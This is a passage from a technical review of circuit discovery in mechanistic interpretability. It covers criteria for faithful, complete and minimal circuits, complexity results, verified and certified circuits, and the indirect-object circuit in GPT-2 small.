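| A₁, A₂, A₄ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| A₂, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 0 |

The circuit with A₁, A₂ and A₃ is fully faithful, but A₄ still operates the OR gate after the circuit is removed, so the network keeps half its score. The circuit with A₁, A₃ and A₄ passes the removal test because A₂ can't operate the AND gate alone. But A₁ can't either, so this circuit gives only half the output when it runs by itself. Swapping A₃ for A₄ in the first circuit, or A₁ for A₂ in the second, gives an equally good circuit, so a researcher who optimises for one test and for small size has no grounds for choosing between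 the two versions.

Only the circuit with all four inputs passes both tests, so together the tests identify a single circuit here. They don't do so in every network, since four circuits tie in the two-chain model. Chen and colleagues assume that each gate feeds the output directly. In the two-chain model, an OR operation stands between each chain and the output, and breaking a chain at any point removes one of the OR operation's inputs.

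Chen and colleagues then looked for the gates in GPT-2 small. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. On the indirect-object task, they cut one or two edges into the same node and measured the change in the output distribution. For AND edges, cutting two did about as much damage as cutting one, and for ADDER edges it did much more. Cutting one OR edge had little effect, partly because an edge is labelled OR only if noising has missed it. The labels also depend on how many edges each search may keep. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be labelled AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits about the same number of edges.

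The edges that Chen and colleagues labelled OR mostly connected heads of the same kind, such as several that help locate the repeated name, to a common recipient. AND edges tended to come from heads with different roles. This pattern would be expected if OR gates combine interchangeable routes and AND gates combine different steps, although Chen and colleagues based it on reading the circuit diagrams.

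To get a more complete circuit, Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in one search. They compared the resulting circuits with ones found by noising alone, on three tasks and at equal numbers of edges, from 100 to 5,000. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit, while the two kinds were about equally faithful. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With trained masks and 5,000 edges on the indirect-object task, two noising circuits differed on about 510 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits did. Arbitrary choices between interchangeable OR inputs would produce such variation. Chen and colleagues concede that the similar faithfulness makes it hard to show directly that the combined circuits are better.

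### Odd verdicts

Niels and Iván collected small examples in which Wang and colleagues' formulas give results that don't fit the plain meaning of the words. In one, a node A performs the task perfectly. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the network adds all three outputs together. The two constants cancel, but if only one of them is present, the answer is completely wrong. Niels and Iván use zero ablation, which gives these scores:

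| Circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| A, −1, +1 | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| A, +1 | 0 |
| A, −1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 |

The full set of three nodes is faithful and complete. It also passes the minimality test, because knocking out any one node lowers the score to 0. But A by itself also passes all three tests. A circuit can therefore meet every criterion while containing a smaller circuit that also meets them, so the criteria don't determine a unique circuit, even when someone checks every subset.

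The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete because it scores 0 and the model scores 1. Deleting +1 makes it complete, although "incomplete" normally means that something is missing. The circuit {A, −1} passes the minimality test even though it would be better without −1, because knocking out −1 raises the score from 0 to 1 and a rise counts as much as a fall in the formula.

Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely a researcher divides the network. If we merge −1 and +1 into one node, knocking it out never changes the score, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting the node again makes the circuit minimal without changing the computation. Niels and Iván find this particularly strange, since a finer division should reveal more unnecessary parts. They also describe the opposite case, in which the network first adds −1 and +1 in a separate summing node. They argue that the full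 circuit then fails the minimality test because knocking out the summing node has no effect. By the formula, however, it does have an effect if K contains the node −1, because the summing node then passes on +1 and makes the answer wrong. Knocking it out raises the score from 0 to 1.

The example with constants relies on zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace −1 with its average, which is also −1, so the constant nodes would never matter and only A would pass all three tests. But the problem returns under mean ablation if the two nodes vary between inputs and still cancel on each one. Niels and Iván suggest calculating minimality for sets of nodes as well as for single nodes. This would detect the cancelling pair, since knocking out both nodes together has no effect, regardless of which other nodes are missing. The two-chain circuit would still pass, because every set of its nodes matters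 for some K.

Their post doesn't deal with the fact that F is an average. If a circuit scores too high on half of the sentences and too low on the other half, |F(M) − F(C)| can be zero even though the circuit never matches the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later addressed this by searching for the inputs on which each of three published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, diverged most from the model's output.

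### What better wording can fix

Some of these conflicts would disappear if researchers worded the criteria differently. Testing groups of nodes handles the cancelling constants, and reporting the K = ∅ case separately prevents a faithfulness failure from being mistaken for a missing part. Papers could also use different terms for "the smallest circuit" and "a circuit in which every node matters for some K".

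Small size and completeness conflict because of the network itself. The two-chain model has two routes to the answer, so a two-node circuit has to leave one out. Researchers can only decide which property they want more. Niels and Iván see arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include backup components. Chang and Bergen knowingly accept a bigram subnetwork that may be neither complete nor unique, because they want a simple base to which other circuits can be added. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour, however, would have to find every route.

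Chang and Bergen define the criteria so that, in principle, only one circuit meets all three. They call a part relevant if it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. A complete circuit contains all the relevant parts, and a minimal circuit contains only relevant parts, so only the full set of relevant parts can be both. That set is also faithful, because removing the irrelevant parts one at a time never changes the behaviour. In the example with constants and zero ablation, the set consists of all three nodes, since −1 and +1 each affect the answer when the other is present. In the two-chain model, it consists of both chains.

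In a trained model, however, almost every part may have some slight effect, so a researcher has to decide how large an effect must be to count. This is hard for the heads that Gao and Gao studied, because each has only a small effect. In Qwen3-4B, one of their three models, about ninety heads in the upper layers read the labels of earlier examples that belong to the same class as the new sentence. Knocking out any one of these heads lowered the score by at most 0.09. Knocking out 20 of them together lowered it by 0.74, while knocking out 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. A rule that discarded every head with an individual effect below 0.1 would discard all of these heads. Requiring each head to matter for some K might not keep them either, since a head that adds a small amount to the output has the same small effect whatever else is missing.

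Gao and Gao also calculated how much each head contributed directly to the answer when they changed the sentence so that the other label became correct. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the direct change, and 46 accounted for 80%. These heads aren't interchangeable, so leaving some out makes the circuit less faithful as well as less complete.

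## What can be proved: the cost of finding minimal circuits, and guarantees

A network with *n* parts has 2^*n* subsets, which is too many to search for a circuit by trying them all. Algorithms such as ACDC test only a tiny fraction of the subsets before returning a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether any algorithm could do much better. They used complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a node, and in most of their problems they run a circuit with all other neurons set to zero.

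### Which questions are hard

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*². The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and those that are also in NP are called NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe there is none.

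The basic problem that Adolfi and colleagues study is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the model on one input. This problem is NP-complete, but checking a candidate is easy because it takes one run of the circuit. If the circuit must match the model on every possible input, even checking is hard, because it means searching for an input on which the circuit fails. That version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and Σ₂ᵖ is thought to be a harder class than NP. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that match the model on a test set can fail elsewhere.

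They classified several other questions in the same way:

| Question | For one input or a finite set | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most *u* neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating at most *u* neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most *k* neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some *k* neurons include a member of every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
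| Does the output survive the loss of any *k* neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many faithful circuits of at most *u* neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which neurons are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another? | polynomial time | open |
| Can we find a faithful circuit and one neuron it can't do without? | polynomial time | open |

coNP contains problems in which a single counterexample proves that the answer is "no", and #P contains problems of counting the solutions to NP problems. The counting result is relevant to whether a behaviour has one circuit or many, because even someone who has a faithful circuit has no generally fast way to count the others of that size.

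A hard problem can still be manageable if its running time grows explosively only with a quantity that stays small in practice. Complexity theorists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable. The question about losing neurons from H is one of them, because the number of combinations to try depends on the size of H and not on the size of the network. Finding a small faithful circuit is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues proved it W[1]-hard, the usual evidence against tractability of this kind, with respect to the network's depth, its largest weight and even the size of the circuit. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000, and a general algorithm is unlikely to avoid that kind of growth in running time.

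Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help much either. The paper rules out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and schemes that can get within any chosen percentage of it by running longer. It also rules out three kinds of algorithm that may sometimes fail or run slowly. These results, like the hardness results, depend on standard assumptions about complexity classes. Researchers can still translate the NP-complete questions into logical satisfiability problems and use solvers that often work well.

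These are all worst-case results, meaning that no fast algorithm handles every network, including those constructed to encode difficult puzzles. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a close parallel, a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three threshold units can classify a set of examples correctly. People still train enormous networks, because the theorem doesn't make every practical case hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also describes its result as a worst-case obstruction, though that result is about shrinking a whole network rather than finding a circuit inside it.

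Trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence is against it, since existing methods often return unfaithful or conflicting circuits. The conflicts are weak evidence, because two methods could also disagree if the network contained several equally good circuits, as the two-chain model does. The basic problem also requires the circuit's output to equal the model's exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a close match. The paper leaves the effect of relaxing that requirement to future work.

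### Four meanings of "minimal"

The last row of the table describes a much weaker goal than finding the smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place two more between them and separate all four with a toy network. It has two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components:

*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six components with XOR. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is always *x*₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs *x*₂ on every input.

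| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | Why the example isn't minimal in the stricter sense above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | no faithful circuit is smaller | *v*₁ | – |
| Subset | removing any set of parts breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ | *v*₁ alone is smaller |
| Local | removing any single part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ | *v*₂ and *v*₃ can go together |
| Quasi | removing at least one particular part breaks it | all six | *v*₆ can go by itself |

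Hadad and colleagues use *v*₁ to *v*₅ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The whole network is a better example, and it shows how little quasi-minimality requires.

Mondorf and colleagues define the minimal circuit as the one with the fewest nodes, which is cardinal minimality. Shi and colleagues' test of single edges is close to local minimality. Wang and colleagues' criterion matches none of the four kinds of minimality. In their two-chain model, the circuit made of both chains meets the criterion but isn't even quasi-minimal, because it still works after any one node is removed.

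A quasi-minimal circuit is quick to find. If the parts are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the circuit, because the full network is faithful and the empty one isn't. A binary search finds such a point by testing the network with half the parts removed, then repeatedly halving the interval between a cutoff that leaves the network faithful and one that doesn't. This takes about 15 tests for the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small. Greedy pruning, which goes through the parts once and deletes each one whose removal keeps the circuit faithful, takes 32,000 tests. Repeating the passes until no single part can be removed guarantees local minimality, but could take about 512 million tests.

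ACDC is a form of greedy pruning. Because it runs in polynomial time, Adolfi and colleagues think it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard. They think its successes come from being well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can share some useful properties with minimal ones while containing many parts that do nothing.

### Why greedy pruning needs monotonicity

In the XOR network, greedy pruning deletes *v*₆ and then stops, regardless of the order in which it tries deletions. It returns five components, although *v*₁ alone would be enough. To reach *v*₁, it would have to pass through circuits that give wrong answers, such as the circuit made up of *v*₁ through *v*₄, and it never accepts an unfaithful circuit.

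This can't happen if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass then returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it returned C, but some smaller circuit C′ inside C was also faithful. When the algorithm tested whether to delete any part of C that isn't in C′, the circuit without that part still contained all of C′. By monotonicity that circuit was faithful, so the algorithm would have deleted the part. But the part is in C, so no such C′ can exist.

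Ordinary faithfulness tests do not guarantee that a faithful circuit stays faithful when parts are added. In Niels and Iván's example of cancelling constants, node A is faithful alone but unfaithful once +1 is added. The faithfulness of at least one published circuit also does not change monotonically as parts are added.

Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by making the test stricter. The circuit must match the model for every input in some region, and for every set of replacement values the excluded parts could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. Adding a part to the circuit then only fixes its activation at one of the values the test already allowed. The proof also requires that if one group of parts can take certain values on one input and another group can take certain values on another, some input in the region produces both at once. This condition is demanding. For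 example, if two neurons compute the same thing, no input makes one high and the other low.

A subset-minimal circuit may still not be the smallest. To look for the smallest, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful. In the two-chain model, the smallest blocking sets are the four pairs with one node from each chain. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and under monotonicity the smallest collection that does so is a smallest faithful circuit. Here that collection is {*a*₁, *a*₂} or {*b*₁, *b*₂}. In a larger network, checking only small blocking sets gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. On a digit classifier, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, some greedily pruned circuits matched the bound in size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed the same test.

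### Guarantees over ranges of inputs

Testing every input in a continuous region sounds impossible, since there are infinitely many. Neural network verification makes it possible by calculating bounds on what a network can output anywhere in the region, and splitting the region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose. Verifiers normally handle one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. For images within a distance ε of a given one, the verifier then tries to prove that

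|circuit's output − model's output| ≤ δ

They also cover a range of replacement values by giving the two halves separate inputs. The model processes any image from the region, and its activations replace those of the excluded parts in the circuit's half.

They ran two versions of greedy pruning on four small vision networks. The first deleted a part if the outputs stayed within δ on a batch of three images. The second deleted it only if the verifier proved that the outputs stayed within δ for all images near those three. Both versions set the deleted parts to zero. The percentages below are the share of circuits from the first version that later turned out to stay within δ for all the nearby images too.

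| Images | Parts in the network | First version: circuits that held | First version: average size | Verified version: average size | Verified version: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
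| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

All the verified circuits held, as their construction guaranteed. When Hadad and colleagues varied the replacement values instead, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held. Verified circuits were only slightly larger than the others in most cases, but took minutes rather than a fraction of a second to find.

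The comparison somewhat favors verification, because the first version used only three images and no altered copies of them. The gap also depends on the score. When the circuit only had to keep the model's chosen digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73% of the unverified digit circuits passed. Wider guarantees require larger circuits. Increasing ε for the digits from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of a verified circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, out of 31 in the network.

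Verification is NP-hard for networks like these. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds, and 1% to 5% of the final robustness checks in the main comparison timed out. They describe transformers as a major remaining challenge for verifiers, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes that proof-based work on circuits still uses small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) addresses this difficulty by changing the model. After attempts to verify circuits found by search failed, the researchers installed a symbolic program as the circuit's attention mechanism, which makes narrow claims about the circuit easier to check.

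### Guarantees when the examples change

*Certified Circuits* addresses another weakness, the tendency of search methods to return different circuits when the examples change. Its procedure works with any search method. It makes 1,000 random subsamples of the examples, deleting each example with probability *p*, and runs the search on each subsample. A component enters the final circuit if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs. If the search leaves it out in more than a fraction τ of the runs, the procedure certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the procedure abstains, and the component stays out of the circuit without a guarantee.

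Suppose *p* is 0.6 and somebody replaces one example. In 60% of subsamples that example is missing anyway, so the change can alter a component's selection rate by at most 0.4. With *r* changes the limit is 1 − *p*^*r*. A component that starts above τ therefore keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − *p*^*r*) is at least 0.5, which gives

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

For *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, *r* is 1. The guarantee covers any *r* additions, deletions or replacements, but it holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the selection rates are estimates.

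The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that certified decisions stay the same after such changes, but its proof shows only that the majority doesn't flip. A component selected in 96% of runs could fall to 56% after one replacement. It would still have a majority, but a new run of the procedure would abstain on it and leave it out of the circuit. Components on which the procedure first abstained could also cross the threshold and enter the circuit.

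This method scales much better than verification, since it only repeats an ordinary search. With stored intermediate results, 1,000 runs on an image classifier took 2.4 times as long as one. The researchers also applied it to GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the model's edges to reach 100% accuracy, compared with 30% for the ordinary search. On the war-dates task, the figures were 1% and 4%. The guarantees there covered 9 and 50 changes to the prompts. The guarantee against 50 changes is less impressive than it sounds, because it required deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per subsample and none in more than a third of them.

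The researchers looked for a separate circuit for each of 100 classes in ResNet-101, a large image classifier, using 50 pictures per class. Certified circuits classified 95% of the pictures correctly with about a third of the network's channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels. The certified circuit for digital watches kept channels that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists.

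But the whole model scores only 78% on the same pictures. On deliberately difficult photographs, the model scores 7% and the certified circuits score 94%. A circuit that does so much better than the model isn't faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense. Each circuit was also tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles.

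## One circuit examined closely: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed the three criteria while working out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Researchers still try out new methods on this circuit, although OpenAI released the model in 2019 and it has only about 124 million parameters. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested claims about circuits in models with up to 7.6 billion. The task was also favourable. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

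### Seven classes of heads

The table lists the circuit's 26 heads by class, with their positions in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The label "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
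| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | read the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

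The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. Induction heads were already known from other work to help a model continue a phrase it has seen before. When "John" comes up again, they find the word that followed it last time and raise that word's probability. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first occurred.

### Path patching

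To find these heads, Wang and colleagues needed to know which heads influence which others. Replacing a head's output with one from a corrupted input doesn't settle this. If the replacement in head 8.10 lowers the score, the head may write to the output directly, or a later head may read what it writes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. It measures the effect of one sending head on a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value of a later head. Here are the steps for testing whether 8.10 affects the query of name mover 9.9:

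1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Start another run on the original sentence. Give 8.10 its output from the three-name sentence, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Let the MLP layers recompute as usual, and record the query that 9.9 would now have.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the query of 9.9 to the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute.
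5. Compare the logit difference with that of the normal run, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from 8.10 to 9.9 through a third head. A route through an MLP layer stays open, so a "direct" effect here means one that passes through no other attention head.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, where each layer adds its output to the running sum:

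output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test the claim that *f*₁ doesn't use *f*₀'s output, a researcher can replace only the innermost *x* with a corrupted input. If the claim is true, the network's output should stay the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test a simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The paths in that account explained 28% of the effect these heads had on the model's loss. Adding the paths by which first-layer heads process the same few tokens raised the figure to 49%.

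### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues began at the output and looked for heads that affect it directly. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching heads 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

Wang and colleagues found that the first three heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and that the more attention these heads gave a name, the more they raised its logit. They then calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For these three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the output, heads 10.7 and 11.10 scored 98%. They speculate that these negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

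*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) checks the heads' roles using only their weights. It classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them. It also found that each of the five heads performs many other operations, so "name mover" describes only what these heads do on this task.

Next, Wang and colleagues asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched paths into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads could be passing on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the order of the two opening names, for example, reverses the position information but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The results roughly fit a sum:

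logit difference ≈ 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *t*

Here *p* is 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is reversed. Similarly, *t* is 1 if the name information is original, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. The average error was 7% of the normal score. When only the position information was reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The model therefore depends more on avoiding a place in the sentence than on avoiding a particular name, which the three-step algorithm doesn't make clear.

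The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with altered positions lowered the score at least 88% as much as the same replacement in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The last step in tracing the circuit backward, from the induction heads' keys, led to the two previous-token heads.

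### The backup heads

Most classes contained several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three they had found all at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had changed their effects. The negative heads lowered the score less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it. Some heads that had contributed very little were now the main contributors. They selected the eight strongest that belonged to no other class, using a cutoff of 2% that they call arbitrary. Only four closely resemble the original name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mainly copies the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". An earlier workshop version of the paper counted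 28 heads in the whole circuit instead of 26.

Path patching had missed the backup heads because it measured each head while the name movers were still working. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that dropout caused this redundancy. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could make the network less dependent on any one part. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that heads like these already oppose the name movers in a normal run, and that ablation merely releases this opposition.

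### Faithfulness and completeness

When every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated, the average logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. The result depends on the type of ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the same heads recovered 0.956 of the model's rescaled score with mean ablation, but 0.644 with resampling.

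Completeness is harder to test because the knocked-out set K can be any subset of the 26 heads, which gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, sets. At one second per set, testing them all would take more than two years.

Wang and colleagues tried removing ten random sets of heads, then each class of heads in turn, and they describe all the resulting incompleteness scores as small. Ten random sets are weak evidence. A random set contains 13 of the 26 heads on average, and removing that many may badly impair both the circuit and the model, in which case their scores will agree whether or not the circuit is complete. Only about 1.4% of all sets contain seven heads or fewer, so a sample of ten will usually include none of them.

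The greedy search found sets of that size. It starts with an empty K, draws ten random heads from the circuit, adds one of them to K, and repeats. Wang and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness scores. The highest was 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal score. With the same few heads removed from both, the circuit and the model therefore differed by almost as much as the model's normal preference for "Mary".

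The circuit is therefore incomplete, but this result doesn't show what is missing. The four sets that Wang and colleagues list each contain four to seven heads from different classes. One combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The search may also have missed worse sets. Wang and colleagues describe it as maximising the incompleteness score, but according to their pseudocode it adds whichever head changes the circuit's own score most, and compares the circuit with the whole model only afterwards.

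### Minimality

For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's normal value, but the changes varied widely:

| Head tested | Other heads knocked out | Circuit's score with the head | Circuit's score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token 0.1 | the other two duplicate-token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 |
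| S-inhibition 8.10 | the other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Negative 10.7 | the other negative head | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| Name mover 9.6 | the other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| Backup 9.0 | the name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Backup head 9.0 barely passes: removing it changes the result by 0.04, and only after many other heads have been removed. Name mover 9.6 passes because the circuit does better without it, which is unexpected for a head that is supposed to supply the answer. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so the test shows that each head has some effect but not that it performs its assigned role.

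These numbers also fit poorly with the faithfulness result. A shortfall of 0.46 implies that the intact circuit scores 3.10, or 87% of the model's score, but the minimality table starts from 2.62, or 74%.

### A simpler circuit that looks more faithful

For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads. It contains the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token classes. It has no backup or negative heads.

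The naive circuit's score is within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differs by 0.46. The naive circuit also has half as many heads, so it does better on both faithfulness and size. Leaving out the negative heads may raise its score, since knocking both of them out of the full circuit raises that circuit's score from 2.62 to 4.07.

The easier completeness tests show that the naive circuit is incomplete. If K contains the three name movers, the naive circuit has no other heads that specialise in copying "Mary", while the model still has its backups and loses only 5% of its score. The model also scored much higher than the naive circuit when K was a random set. The full circuit does better than the naive one without the name movers, although its score still falls by 19% in the minimality table, from 2.62 to 2.11. When a greedy search chose K, the two circuits had similarly large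 incompleteness scores. The 13 additional heads therefore made the circuit behave more like the model after some sets of heads were removed, but not after removal of the sets found by the greedy search, which were the most revealing.

### Sentences that repeat both names

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. As a control, they added a sentence mentioning John instead.

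| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | How often the model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause of the errors. The result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, and Wang and colleagues used the circuit to decide where to look for such errors. But they tested the whole model, so the result gives no evidence that these particular 26 heads are the right ones. They concede that someone could have found the examples without the circuit.

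Both names also occur twice in these passages, so the three-step algorithm would discard both and return no answer. The model still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads now attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They hadn't analysed this pattern, which can't occur in the original sentences.

### What the account leaves out

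The 87% is the score of the 26 heads and all 12 MLP layers together, because the MLP layers stayed intact in these tests. When Wang and colleagues knocked out only the first MLP layer, the logit difference changed sign. Knocking out any one of the other 11 had little effect, but knocking out all 11 at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The circuit does not explain what these layers contribute.

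Wang and colleagues list other gaps. They didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how induction heads produce a pointer to a position. They also lacked the time to check in the weights whether the duplicate-token heads detect matching words and copy their positions.

The circuit also fails to explain most of the model's mistakes. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The high agreement is weak evidence for the circuit, because a program that always gave the right name would agree with the model on over 99% of all sentences and reproduce none of its errors.

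Zhang and colleagues then added 63 nodes, each a head at a particular position. On new sentences, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. Replacing it with information from a sentence about a snack returned the circuit to the right name in 107 of the 137 errors studied. So the object affects which name the model chooses, although the three-step algorithm ignores it.

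It is also unclear how much of the circuit carries over to other models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads that directly affect its output don't attend to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a similar circuit in that model, but with a negative head that seems to lower the logit of the repeated name in particular.

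Even models of the same size can differ. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from another sentence, usually make the model give that sentence's answer. This is a much weaker requirement than requiring the heads to do the task without the rest of the model. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two each. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

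## Finding what a circuit has left out

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only because they knocked out all three name movers at once. Most automated searches score heads or edges one at a time, because testing even every pair of GPT-2 small's heads would take more than 10,000 knockouts. These searches can miss parts that perform the same function.

### Overdetermination and preemption

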